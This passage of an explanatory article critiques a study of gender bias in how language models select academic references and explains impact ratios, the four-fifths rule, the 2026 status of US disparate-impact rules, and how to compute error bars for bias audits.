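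He also reads too much into the women's SRR in pools with a female majority. It was generally around 1, which he interprets as appropriate selection, but a majority's SRR can stay near 1 even when the model favors the minority. If GPT-4o picked men at 1.04 times the women's rate from a pool of 40 women and 8 men, the women's SRR would be 0.99 and the men's would be 1.03. An impact ratio would show the preference more clearly.

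### Two preferences behind four comparisons

The four rows in the table might seem to be four separate findings, but the fixed number of selections ties them together. Write w for women's selection rates and m for men's, with a subscript showing whether the gender is the minority or the majority. If the model always returns ten references, then

n_min × w_min + n_maj × m_maj = 10

n_min × m_min + n_maj × w_maj = 10

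where n_min and n_maj are the sizes of the minority and majority. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

m_maj − w_maj = (n_min / n_maj) × (m_min − w_min)

The gap between the genders as majorities is therefore the gap between them as minorities, multiplied by a fraction smaller than 1. This is why the results for majorities had to resemble those for minorities, which the paper reports they "largely mirror". The formula also helps explain a pattern that the paper presents as a contrast. GPT-4o's preference for men was slightly stronger with smaller minorities when the genders were compared as minorities, but slightly stronger with larger minorities when they were compared as majorities. In a 48-item pool, the multiplier is 8/40 = 0.2 for a minority of 8 and 16/32 = 0.5 for a minority of 16. The same gap between minorities would produce a gap between majorities two and a half times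 as large in the pool with a minority of 16.

Two equations link the four selection rates, so only two of the rates can vary freely. A model's preference for men and its preference for the majority gender are therefore enough to summarize it. Both preferences favor men in a male-majority pool, but they oppose each other in a female-majority pool. The average of the two within-pool NSDs gives the preference for men, and half their difference gives the preference for the majority. The results, converted to impact ratios, are roughly as follows.

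| Model | Men's rate ÷ women's, without the majority effect | Majority's rate ÷ minority's, without the gender effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.00 | 1.04 |

The OpenAI models therefore responded mainly to gender, and the Claude models mainly to which gender was in the majority. Claude Sonnet's preference disappears when the genders are compared in matching positions, because it favored men in male-majority lists about as much as it favored women in female-majority lists. Someone who tested it only with male-majority lists would have found a preference for men and might have expected it in all lists.

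He attributes both preferences to the models' internal representations, but the experiment did not examine how either arises. It does rule out differences in paper quality as the cause of the majority effect, since every reference alternated between the minority and the majority.

The figures also qualify two of the paper's broader statements. The first is the suggestion that more advanced models tend to show stronger biases. GPT-4o had a stronger preference for men than GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Sonnet's overall preference for the majority was no stronger than that of the smaller Claude Haiku. The second is the abstract's "persistent preference for male-authored references", which fits GPT-4o well, GPT-4o-mini weakly, and the Claude models not at all once the majority effect is removed.

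### Do larger pools amplify the bias?

He found that the gap between men's and women's SRRs grew with the size of the pool, and concluded that more competitive selection amplifies bias. But the model chose ten references from every pool, so the selected fraction fell from 50% in pools of 20 to 33% in pools of 30 and 21% in pools of 48. The same preference produces a larger ratio when a smaller fraction is selected.

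The scoring model from the previous section gives an idea of how much larger. There, men's odds of selection are always 1.2 times women's.

| References chosen | Pool size | Selected fraction | Men's rate ÷ women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 30 | 33% | 1.13 |
| 10 | 48 | 21% | 1.16 |
| 30 | 48 | 62.5% | 1.07 |

The distance from parity grows by about 60% from the smallest pool to the largest, although the preference never changes. Some of the widening that He observed should therefore be expected even without amplification. Language models may not follow this curve exactly, so it would be wrong to subtract 60% and treat the rest as the true effect. A fairer comparison would keep the selected fraction constant by asking for 10 references out of 20, 15 out of 30 and 24 out of 48.

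The minority's share of the pool also changed. The minorities had 2, 5, 6, 8, 10 or 16 references, and the rotation works only when the minority's size divides evenly into the pool's. With these sizes, a 20-item and a 48-item unbalanced pool cannot have the same gender mix. An SRR depends on pool share, so it can differ between these pools even when the impact ratio is constant.

He varied the number of selections in a separate test of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, up to 30 references out of 48. The NSD tended to decrease as the models chose more, though not significantly, and He considered the remaining bias "not trivial". A decrease cannot show that asking for a longer list makes a model less biased, because the NSD would shrink even if the model's underlying preference, measured in odds, stayed the same. In the table, going from 10 to 30 selections out of 48 cuts the distance from parity by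 more than half. If a model's NSD fell by much less than that, its underlying preference would have become stronger.

### Differences between fields

He grouped the 22 fields into six broad areas. When each gender was the minority, GPT-4o's NSD ranged from 0.025 in the social sciences (an impact ratio of 1.05) to 0.053 in the natural sciences (1.11). Medicine (0.051), agriculture (0.050) and engineering (0.046) were near the top of that range, and the humanities (0.028) near the bottom.

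The paper describes the social sciences as having the least bias across all models, which fits the results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet. But GPT-4o-mini's result was nearer to zero in the natural sciences, and Claude Haiku's preference in female-majority pools was larger in the social sciences than overall (a magnitude of 0.041 versus 0.030).

He suggests that the models may be amplifying the gender balance of each discipline, since women are well represented in the social sciences and agriculture has historically been male-dominated. The evidence for this is thin. Agriculture had only 30 articles, compared with 210 in the natural sciences, and the table of NSDs gives no standard errors, so readers cannot tell which differences are larger than chance would produce. Engineering is also heavily male, but GPT-4o-mini's NSD there was only 0.006 when each gender was the minority, compared with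 0.040 in medicine.

### A prompt against bias

Removing the authors' names would be the most direct remedy, but he notes that names are often useful for choosing references, so he tested a prompt instead. It told GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet to put relevance first, not to systematically prefer male authors or the majority gender, and not to guess gender from names. The NSDs fell only modestly, and the improvement was neither significant nor consistent. In pools with a female majority, the preference for the majority grew.

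Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, had more success with a forceful prompt, although they studied prestige instead of gender. They asked eight models to recommend one of ten papers, then swapped signs of prestige, such as venues and citation counts, between prominent and obscure papers while keeping titles and abstracts the same. With a neutral prompt, the swap changed 44% of the recommendations. A mild instruction to ignore prestige lowered this to 42%, and a forceful one lowered it to 31%.

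For the three commercial models in that study (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash), the mild instruction made things worse, raising the rate of changed recommendations by an average of 3.9 percentage points. The emphatic instruction differed in content as well as tone, since only it told the models to ignore publication venues, which had been the strongest signal of prestige in a pilot test. Its advantage may come partly from naming the right cue. He's prompt explicitly named both preferences, so a failure to name them cannot explain why it had so little effect.

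### What the paper leaves out

The graphs mark levels of statistical significance, but the paper does not name the test that produced them. The error bars show "standard errors across experimental replicates", but the paper does not define a replicate, which could be a reference, an article or a list. The choice affects how long the bars should be. The paper also does not mention any correction for multiple comparisons.

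Four models, each tested on six pairs of unbalanced pools with four comparisons per pair, give 96 tests, not counting the balanced pools. If names had no effect, chance alone would produce about five results below the 0.05 threshold on average. GPT-4o's results are hard to attribute to chance, because in the matched-minority comparison they were significant in every condition and always favored men. An isolated significant result for one of the other models could more easily be due to chance.

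Some smaller omissions make the results harder to reproduce or compare. The text names the Anthropic models only as "Claude Sonnet" and "Claude Haiku", although Anthropic has released several versions of each. It also describes the primary outcome as the percentage-point difference between observed and expected selection, but reports SRRs and NSDs instead.

### Newer models and related studies

The four models have been retired or are scheduled to be. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists every version of Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku that was available when He released the study in August 2025 as retired, and requests to them fail. OpenAI plans to shut down access to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini through its programming interface on January 14, 2027. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the gender experiment on current models. An exact replication would be impossible on the newest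 Claude models because Anthropic no longer lets users set their temperature. A new study would need to run each list several times to separate the effect of the names from random variation.

The closest follow-up is the prestige experiment, which also kept the papers' content fixed. In the original lists, papers from the top prestige tier were 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of the recommendations, an SRR of 1.74. When Jinadu and colleagues swapped the prestige details, the same papers received 32.5% of the recommendations, and their SRR fell to 1.08. The swap changed 22% to 27% of the commercial models' recommendations and 33% to 63% of those from five smaller open models. Some of those changes probably reflect chance, since the models ran at their default settings and could have answered the same prompt differently. The experiment shows that newer models still respond to information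 about a paper's authors and venue, but it did not vary gender.

Herman, Kovacs and colleagues (2025) studied references that a model supplies from memory. In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models in Academic Knowledge Production*, they asked ChatGPT-4o to write literature reviews in 26 research areas and compared its references with OpenAlex, a large database of publications. The model tended to cite papers with a higher proportion of women authors, the opposite of what He found for GPT-4o. The results don't necessarily conflict, because ChatGPT-4o also favored recent papers, and that alone would raise the proportion of women it cites in fields where women's share of authorship has grown.

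Invented references seem to skew toward male names instead. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) compared citations of nonexistent papers credited to real people with real citations from the same month and field. The invented citations credited authors with male names 6.4 percentage points more often, a relative increase of 7.6%. These figures imply that male names accounted for about 84% of the real citations and 91% of the invented ones. The ratio for men is then only 1.08, but everyone else's share drops from about 16% to 9%, a ratio of roughly 0.6.

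In *Whose Name Comes Up? II*, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) asked 22 models to name experts in physics without giving them a list to choose from. Adding web search to Google's Gemini models improved the technical quality of their answers but reduced gender parity. A reference tool that searches before it selects could therefore introduce an imbalance that He's experiment, which used fixed pools, was not designed to detect.

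A model's judgments can also differ by gender when it sees no names. Kousha (2026), in *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?*, had ChatGPT score 89,744 journal articles from a UK research assessment with the author information removed. Articles with male first authors still received slightly higher scores in most subject areas, possibly because of differences in topic, method or journal. If ChatGPT had selected the highest-scoring articles, men's SRR would probably have been above 1 in those subjects, and names could not have been the cause.

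## How far from 1 does a ratio have to be to matter?

No single distance from 1 separates serious disparities from trivial ones. The best-known threshold is 0.8, which US agencies adopted in 1978 to help decide which hiring procedures deserved a closer look. A disparity's importance depends more on how many people it affects, and how often, than on its distance from 1, so a disparity with a ratio of 0.95 can do more harm than one with a ratio of 0.75.

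How far a ratio is from 1 is also a separate question from whether the gap is due to chance. A ratio of 0.99 measured over millions of decisions may reflect a real difference that is too small to matter, while a ratio of 0.6 among ten applicants may be due to chance alone.

### The four-fifths rule

The rule is in section 4D of the Uniform Guidelines, part of the EEOC's regulations. Federal enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, and generally will not if it is above four-fifths.

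The word "generally" covers exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group more than others from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the minority or female applicants atypical. For example, a campaign might attract many women with little relevant experience, and their selection rate would fall even if the employer judged each application as before.

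When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period or at how the same procedure performed elsewhere. If an employer has not kept records, and a group makes up a smaller share of a job than of the relevant labor market, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

Under section 3A of the guidelines, the agencies consider a procedure with adverse impact discriminatory unless the employer has *validated* it or met the guidelines' alternative conditions. Employers usually validate a procedure by producing evidence that it predicts or reflects job performance.

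### Why 0.8 is the wrong mark for an SRR

The four-fifths rule applies to impact ratios, so comparing an SRR with its 0.8 threshold is a mistake. An SRR divides by the selection rate of the whole pool, which the disadvantaged group's low rate pulls down. In the 20-applicant example, the women's SRR was 0.80, exactly at the threshold, but their impact ratio was 0.75, which is below it.

If there are two groups and the less selected one has pool share p, an impact ratio of 0.8 corresponds to

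SRR = 0.8 / (1 − 0.2p)

| Pool share of the less selected group | SRR when the impact ratio is 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 |
| 25% | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.89 |
| 75% | 0.94 |
| 95% | 0.99 |

The error is small for a small minority and grows with the group's share of the pool. In a balanced pool, someone who flagged only SRRs below 0.8 would miss every impact ratio between 0.67 and 0.80.

### Rejection rates and percentage points

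For rejections, layoffs and other unwanted outcomes, analysts often replace the rule's 0.8 threshold with its reciprocal, 1.25. They then flag a group's rejection rate if it is more than 1.25 times another group's.

The two marks usually set different thresholds, because a rejection ratio is rarely the reciprocal of the impact ratio. They coincide only when the groups' selection rates are about 56% and 44%. The 1.25 mark is stricter when the higher rate is above 56%, and the four-fifths mark is stricter when it is below. Every row of the next table has an impact ratio of exactly 0.80.

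| Higher selection rate | Lower selection rate | Gap | Rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1 point | 1.01 |
| 20% | 16% | 4 points | 1.05 |
| 50% | 40% | 10 points | 1.20 |
| 90% | 72% | 18 points | 2.80 |

In the first row, equal treatment would advance one more person out of every 100 in the disadvantaged group, compared with 18 more in the last row. The result under the four-fifths rule is the same for both rows.

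In 2020, the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), which monitors federal contractors, adopted sliding scales that considered the gap in percentage points as well as the ratio. Adding the gap distinguishes the first row from the last. A sliding scale also makes the four-fifths cutoff less abrupt. With a fixed cutoff, a move from 0.81 to 0.79 changes whether a ratio passes but hardly changes anyone's chances of being selected.

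President Trump has since revoked Executive Order 11246, which gave OFCCP much of its authority over contractors. But the contractor version of the guidelines was still in the Code of Federal Regulations on June 16, 2026, according to the eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978).

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires impact ratios but sets no minimum value for them. An employer may not use an automated hiring tool covered by the law unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, comparing each category with the one selected at the highest rate.

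Some tools give applicants a score instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a *scoring rate*, the share of a category that scores above the median of the whole sample. About half of the sample always scores above the median, so the audit in effect measures the tool at a selected fraction of 50%.

Suppose a tool scores equal numbers of men and women, and men's odds of selection are 1.5 times women's at every cutoff. A median-based audit would record an impact ratio of 0.82 for women, just above the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. If the employer then interviewed only the top 5%, the ratio would be 0.68. A published ratio from a median-based audit is therefore a poor guide to the ratio at a stricter cutoff, and a reader who compares it with 0.8 may be wrongly reassured.

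### Where the guidelines stand now

The federal guidelines were still in force in early December 2026, although the administration was trying to withdraw them.

The effort began with Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, which concerned *disparate-impact liability*, the doctrine from *Griggs* that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its effects. The order aimed to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Justice Department has quoted the order's claim that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination. After the order, the department and the EEOC stopped using the doctrine in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on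 Hiring Tests* (2026).

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, issued June 9, 2026, makes a constitutional argument that liability for unequal effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. New Haven had discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others, and the Court ruled that doing so was itself discrimination.

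The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting intentional discrimination. An employer would only need to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The plaintiff would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one. Statistics could still count as evidence of intent, so an impact ratio of 0.6 would remain relevant in court but carry less weight by itself. The regulations the office declared unlawful concern validation studies and affirmative action, and the office's reasoning would apply equally to a threshold of 0.7 or 0.9.

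The opinion is not law, as Crowell & Moring pointed out, and it acknowledges that the guidelines are still in effect. The agencies must act to withdraw them formally. On October 16, 2026, the White House received two rules for review, one from the EEOC and one from the Justice Department, that would rescind the guidelines. Both were still pending on December 4, according to the government's public list, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, so the EEOC has missed its November target for final action.

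The disparate-impact framework would remain law even if the guidelines were withdrawn, because Congress wrote it into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still enforce it. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), employers would mainly lose an officially approved method of showing that a test is job-related. It is unclear whether courts would still find that method persuasive.

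A separate EEOC proposal may matter more for anyone who wants to calculate a ratio. It would end the requirement that employers keep records that allow their selection procedures to be analyzed by race, sex and ethnicity. Auditors need counts for each group to compute an impact ratio, even if they replace the 0.8 mark with a better one. As of July 2026, the proposal still had to go through public comment.

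### Critics of the rule, and replies

Statisticians and personnel researchers have long complained that the four-fifths rule raises false alarms. In 2006, Philip Roth, Philip Bobko and Fred Switzer published simulations in which it often flagged groups whose underlying selection rates were equal.

Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for a job, and each applicant has an independent 20% chance of selection. Chance alone will put one sex's selection rate below four-fifths of the other's about 56% of the time. With 500 of each, the figure falls to about 8%. Such gaps are more likely when there are more groups, because the rule compares each group with the one that happened to have the highest rate.

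The usual reply is that section 4D of the guidelines already makes an exception for small, statistically insignificant differences. That answers the objection for an agency that reads the whole section, but not for an auditor who uses 0.8 as an automatic cutoff.

The rule also misses large effects. If a company selects 10% of 100,000 men and 8.5% of 100,000 women, the impact ratio of 0.85 is above the cutoff, but the company selects 1,500 fewer women than men. The exception for smaller differences could cover this case, but only if someone examines ratios above the cutoff. Section 4D gives no figure for practical significance.

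Critics in algorithmic fairness also object that a legal rule of thumb has turned into a technical standard. Developers can easily program a check for 0.8, and some treat a model that passes as free of disparate impact. The hiring-software company pymetrics, for example, tested its models against the four-fifths rule before deploying them. But the ratio is only the start of a legal case. The later steps are to determine whether the procedure is related to the job and whether a less harmful alternative exists, and neither can be determined from a ratio. The 0.8 threshold also has no legal standing in most of the other areas where developers use it, such as ranking search results or choosing references.

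People have long stated the four-fifths rule more strictly than it is written. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, an early quantitative study in *Management Science*, summarized it as saying that below four-fifths, "disproportionate impact will be concluded". The codified text is much weaker, since it treats a low ratio as evidence and allows exceptions.

Defenders of the rule reply that it was only ever a trigger for closer scrutiny, and the wording of section 4D partly supports them. But once the agencies find adverse impact, section 3A requires the employer to justify the procedure, which can be expensive. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 pieces of "essential" documentation for one type of validation study, 25 for another and 19 for a third. That much work gives employers a strong reason to stay above 0.8 by any available means, so the number has more influence than a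 mere trigger would.

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, thinks the point of the law is to make employers justify how they select people. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) argues that any screening device should have to measure what the job requires, and that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain. On this view, a low ratio is useful because it makes someone ask what the tool measures. The two sides may disagree less on this point than they seem to, because OPM dropped the guidelines but kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related and rest on a sound job analysis.

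The objection about false alarms and the defence of the rule as a trigger are compatible. A rough threshold is useful for deciding where to look, as long as someone follows up. It is much less useful as the last step of an audit, which is what it becomes when software prints "pass" at 0.81.

### Judging small gaps by the people affected

Multiplying the gap between the selection rates by the size of the disadvantaged group gives the number of its members who lose out.

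Suppose a small employer advances 10% of men and 8% of the 100 women who apply. The ratio is 0.80, and two more women would have advanced at the men's rate. Now suppose a hiring platform screens 5 million men and 5 million women, and advances 10% of the men and 9.8% of the women. The ratio is 0.98, which most audits would ignore, but 10,000 more women would have advanced at the men's rate. If the number of places is fixed, equalizing the rates would lower the men's rate slightly and move 5,000 places from men to women.

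The same reasoning applies to reference selection. GPT-4o's preference for men in male-majority lists left female-authored papers with roughly one fewer place in every 12 lists. No scholar would notice that, but over a million lists from similar pools, it would add up to about 80,000 places.

How much a gap matters depends on the stakes as well as the number of people affected. A gap that is tolerable in a tool that suggests papers may be intolerable in one that rejects job applicants, even if the ratios and the totals are the same, because losing a job offer can change a person's life, while being left off a reading list does an author little harm.

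### Small gaps over several stages

Hiring usually involves a series of screens, each applied to the people who passed the one before. The impact ratios of successive stages multiply, and so do SRRs if each stage's pool consists of the people who passed the previous stage.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and each of five screens advances 50% of the remaining men and 47.5% of the remaining women. The impact ratio at each screen is 0.95, well above four-fifths. On average, about 31 men and 24 women get through all five, and the ratio for the whole process is 0.95⁵, or 0.77.

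| Ratio at each stage | After 2 stages | After 3 stages | After 5 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The multiplication is exact, but the ratio may not stay the same at every stage. If an early screen wrongly removes many women near the cutoff, the women who remain may be stronger on average than the men who remain, and a fair later screen would select them at a higher rate. But if all the screens respond to the same irrelevant cue, each may repeat the penalty. Only data from the whole process can distinguish these cases.

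The guidelines start with the whole hiring process, which they call the "bottom line". If the whole process shows adverse impact, the employer should examine each component. If it does not, the agencies will usually leave the components alone, except where a procedure helps to perpetuate past discrimination in job assignments, or where courts have found that a specific requirement, such as a minimum height or the absence of an arrest record, is unrelated to similar jobs. The Supreme Court gave applicants more protection in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), holding that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory step. An audit of a single AI screen is therefore informative, but a ratio of 0.95 at that screen does not establish that the whole hiring process is close to parity.

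Repeated chances bring the ratio closer to 1, the opposite of what repeated hurdles do. If a man has a 5% chance of an interview per application and a woman has a 4% chance, the ratio is 0.80. If each applies to 20 employers who decide independently, his chance of at least one interview is 64% and hers is 56%, a ratio of 0.87. But if all 20 employers use the same tool and it always gives the same applicant the same result, the other 19 applications add nothing, and the ratio stays at 0.80. A modest bias in a widely shared tool can therefore do more harm than the same bias spread across many independent employers.

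### Choosing a negligible range in advance

An auditor can do better than borrowing 0.8 by deciding, before anyone sees the results, how large a gap would be acceptable given its consequences. To do this, they need to know how many people the tool will screen, how rejection would harm them, how many other screens they face and what fraction the tool will select.

An employer with five screens might decide that women's selection rate over the whole process should be no more than 5% below men's. If the employer splits that allowance equally among the screens, each needs an impact ratio of at least 0.99. If the AI tool is the only screen, 0.95 is enough. To protect men equally, the upper limit should be the reciprocal of the lower one, which gives a range of about 0.99 to 1.01 in the first case and 0.95 to 1.05 in the second.

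If the tool rejects only a few applicants, the employer should set the limit on the rejection ratio rather than the impact ratio, which will almost always be close to 1 even if the tool rejects one group much more often than another.

Choosing the acceptable range before measuring the ratio matters because almost any result can be made to look acceptable afterward. Once the ratio turns out to be 0.93, a vendor has an incentive to set the limit at 0.90 and a critic to set it at 0.95. Writing down the range first, along with the groups and stage it applies to, prevents this. Choosing the range still takes judgment, as choosing four-fifths did, but other people can dispute a limit more easily if it is published with reasons. The National Law Review article instead advises employers to analyze their workforce data under attorney-client privilege, so outsiders may never learn what gap the company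 considered negligible.

An equivalence test can check whether a ratio lies inside the chosen range, but a narrower range requires more decisions. Showing that the ratio lies between 0.99 and 1.01 takes roughly 500 times as many as showing that it lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

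## What do the standard errors and error bars describe?

A standard error describes how much a ratio would vary if someone repeated the study. Repeating it could mean sending the same prompts again or starting over with new candidates and new jobs. The second usually produces more variation. Two audits can therefore report the same ratio from the same number of decisions but have error bars of very different lengths, even if both calculated them correctly.

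### Independent decisions

The simplest case is a record in which each applicant's outcome has no bearing on anyone else's. Write s_a and s_b for two groups' selection rates, and n_a and n_b for their numbers of candidates. The usual method works with the natural logarithm of the impact ratio. Its variance, which is the square of its standard error, is approximately

(1 − s_a) / (n_a s_a) + (1 − s_b) / (n_b s_b)

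Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, an impact ratio of 0.80. The variance of the ratio's logarithm is 0.6/40 + 0.5/50 = 0.025, so its standard error is 0.158. The logarithm of 0.80 is −0.223, and 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range from −0.533 to 0.087. Converting back from logarithms gives a 95% interval from 0.59 to 1.09, so these 200 decisions are compatible with either a severe shortfall or a slight advantage for women.

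The same interval can be converted into one for the SRR. If p is the group's pool share, then

SRR = impact ratio / (1 − p + p × impact ratio)

When women are half of the pool, their SRR is 0.89, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.04. The conversion shortens the interval by moving both ends closer to 1, but it doesn't make the data more informative.

For a large majority, the shrinkage can be extreme. Close to parity, the standard error of a group's SRR is about 1 − p times that of the impact ratio, where p is the group's share of the pool. If women are 5% of a pool and the impact ratio has a standard error of 0.20, the standard error is 0.19 for the women's SRR and 0.01 for the men's. A graph of the men's SRR would show a point near 1 with a barely visible error bar, which would look like precise evidence of parity even though the data could not rule out an impact ratio of 0.7.

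### How many decisions a narrow interval needs

If a model chooses half of each group and there are n candidates per group, the variance is 2/n. For the interval to extend only 5% either side of 1, 1.96 × √(2/n) must equal 0.05, so n is about 3,100. Narrowing the interval to 1% either side takes 25 times as many candidates, about 77,000 per group, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

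| Selection rate in both groups | Candidates per group for ±5% | Number selected per group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 340 | 310 |
| 50% | 3,100 | 1,500 |
| 10% | 27,700 | 2,800 |
| 1% | 304,000 | 3,000 |

When selection is rare, precision depends almost entirely on how many people the model selects, and rejections add little. The first row requires fewer candidates, but an impact ratio hardly changes when nearly everyone passes. To estimate the rejection ratio as precisely at that stage, an auditor would need 27,700 candidates per group, as in the 10% row.

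The smaller group also limits precision. If a tool selects half of 100 women and half of 10,000 men, the interval runs from 0.82 to 1.22, and adding another million men would barely narrow it. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* cites a related rule from a 2013 paper by Cho that the larger sample should come from the group with the lower rate. For example, if the rates are 60% and 40%, estimating their ratio of 1.5 to within 0.3 requires at least 208 people from the first group and 260 from the second.

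### The ratio or its logarithm

An analyst can also skip the logarithm and put a symmetric interval around the ratio itself. The standard error is then roughly the ratio multiplied by the standard error of its logarithm. For 40 of 100 against 50 of 100, that is 0.80 × 0.158, or 0.126. The interval runs from 0.55 to 1.05, compared with 0.59 to 1.09 using the logarithm.

Specialists disagree about which interval to use. Morris and Lobsenz (2000), who studied adverse impact in hiring, recommended reporting the ratio with an interval based on its logarithm. The fair housing article recommends the direct interval except in samples of about 50 or fewer, where it behaves erratically and its lower end can fall below zero. In 1,500 comparisons using income data from the 50 US states, the log method conflicted 21 times with a test of the difference between the two rates, and the direct method agreed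 with the test each of those times. Those 21 cases had small samples, between 10 and 52.

The article argues in part that courts prefer the more cautious of two methods. But it deals with ratios of harm, which are above 1 when a protected group does worse. The direct method is more cautious for those ratios because it always puts the lower end of the interval lower, which makes it harder for that end to stay above 1. For an impact ratio below 1, the upper end has to stay below 1 instead, and the direct method is less cautious.

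If a tool selects 68 of 170 women and 85 of 170 men, the ratio is again 0.80. The direct interval runs from 0.61 to 0.99 and excludes parity, while the log interval runs from 0.63 to 1.01 and includes it. A test of the difference between the rates gives a p-value of 0.06, which agrees with the log interval. If the analyst divides the men's rate by the women's, the direct interval runs from 0.95 to 1.55 and includes parity. The log method avoids this inconsistency because swapping the groups turns each end of the interval into its reciprocal. It is therefore the better default for impact ratios, though with thousands of decisions the two methods give nearly the same interval.

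Neither method works when a group has almost no selections. If a model picks none of ten women, the logarithm of the ratio is undefined, and the direct formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found similar failures in tests of language models. In its simulations with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with fewer questions.

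They recommend a Bayesian method for small samples. It starts by treating every possible rate as equally plausible, then updates on the data. A computer draws thousands of plausible pairs of rates, and the analyst calculates the quantity of interest for each pair. For an impact ratio, the analyst divides one rate by the other and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

### Pairs and matched names

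The variance formula assumes that one candidate's success doesn't affect another's. This is false when a model must choose between two résumés, because every win for the man is a loss for the woman. Near parity, the true variance of the log impact ratio is then twice what the formula gives, so estimating the ratio to within 5% takes about 6,100 contests rather than the 3,100 the formula implies. The error is much smaller on longer lists with a fixed number of places. With 20 candidates, the formula understates the variance by only about 5%.

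Matching has the opposite effect. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 résumés separately, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. It passes 450 under both names, 50 only under the man's and 30 only under the woman's. The pass rates are 50% and 48%, a ratio of 0.96. Treating these as 2,000 unrelated decisions gives an interval from 0.88 to 1.05. But the 450 résumés that pass either way, and the 470 that fail either way, tell us nothing about which name the tool prefers. The variance for matched data is the number of résumés whose outcome changed, divided by the product of the two pass counts:

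(50 + 30) / (500 × 480) = 0.00033

The standard error falls from 0.046 to 0.018, and the interval now runs from 0.926 to 0.995. Analyzing the results of a name-swapping audit as unmatched loses much of its precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the same advice for comparing two language models on the same questions, and calls the gain in precision "free".

### What changed between repetitions?

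In experiments on language models, the standard error often comes from the spread among replicates, so its meaning depends on what the experimenter varied.

| What changes | What the standard error describes |
|---|---|
| Only the sampling seed, which sets the random choices in the output | The model's randomness on these exact prompts |
| The order of the candidates | How the result varies with order, for these candidates |
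| The names | How it would vary with other names of the same kind |
| The jobs or articles | How it would vary with new tasks of the same kind |

Most readers want to know about new tasks, but many published error bars cover only the first row. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, sends one prompt many times. It notes that this repetition averages out randomness in the model's output, but that measuring the effect of a prompt's wording requires a sample of prompts. It also warns that if the vendor changes the model during a study, the drift can look like noise.

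This problem is most extreme at temperature 0. Suppose a model that always gives the same answer picks the man in 52 of 100 pairs. Every rerun also gives 52, so the standard error across reruns is zero. But the pairs are a sample, and another 100 would typically give a count about five higher or lower. The impact ratio for men is 52/48, or 1.08, and a 95% interval that accounts for the sampling of pairs runs from 0.73 to 1.60. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses similar numbers to separate *prediction noise*, which comes from rerunning a model on the same questions, from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. Their variances add up to the total variance.

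Temperature 0 can also change what is measured. A model that picks the man 55% of the time at its normal temperature would pick him every time at 0, because it always takes the likelier answer. For this reason, Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, and works through a case in which doing so triples the variance between questions. Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers either. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study in which a model's accuracy still varied between runs at that setting, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

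A narrow standard error can still be correct. An employer checking one fixed prompt for one recurring job may care only about the model's randomness on that prompt. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has wider intervals, and two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. Auditors have to decide which of the two they are estimating.

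### Where to spend the repetitions

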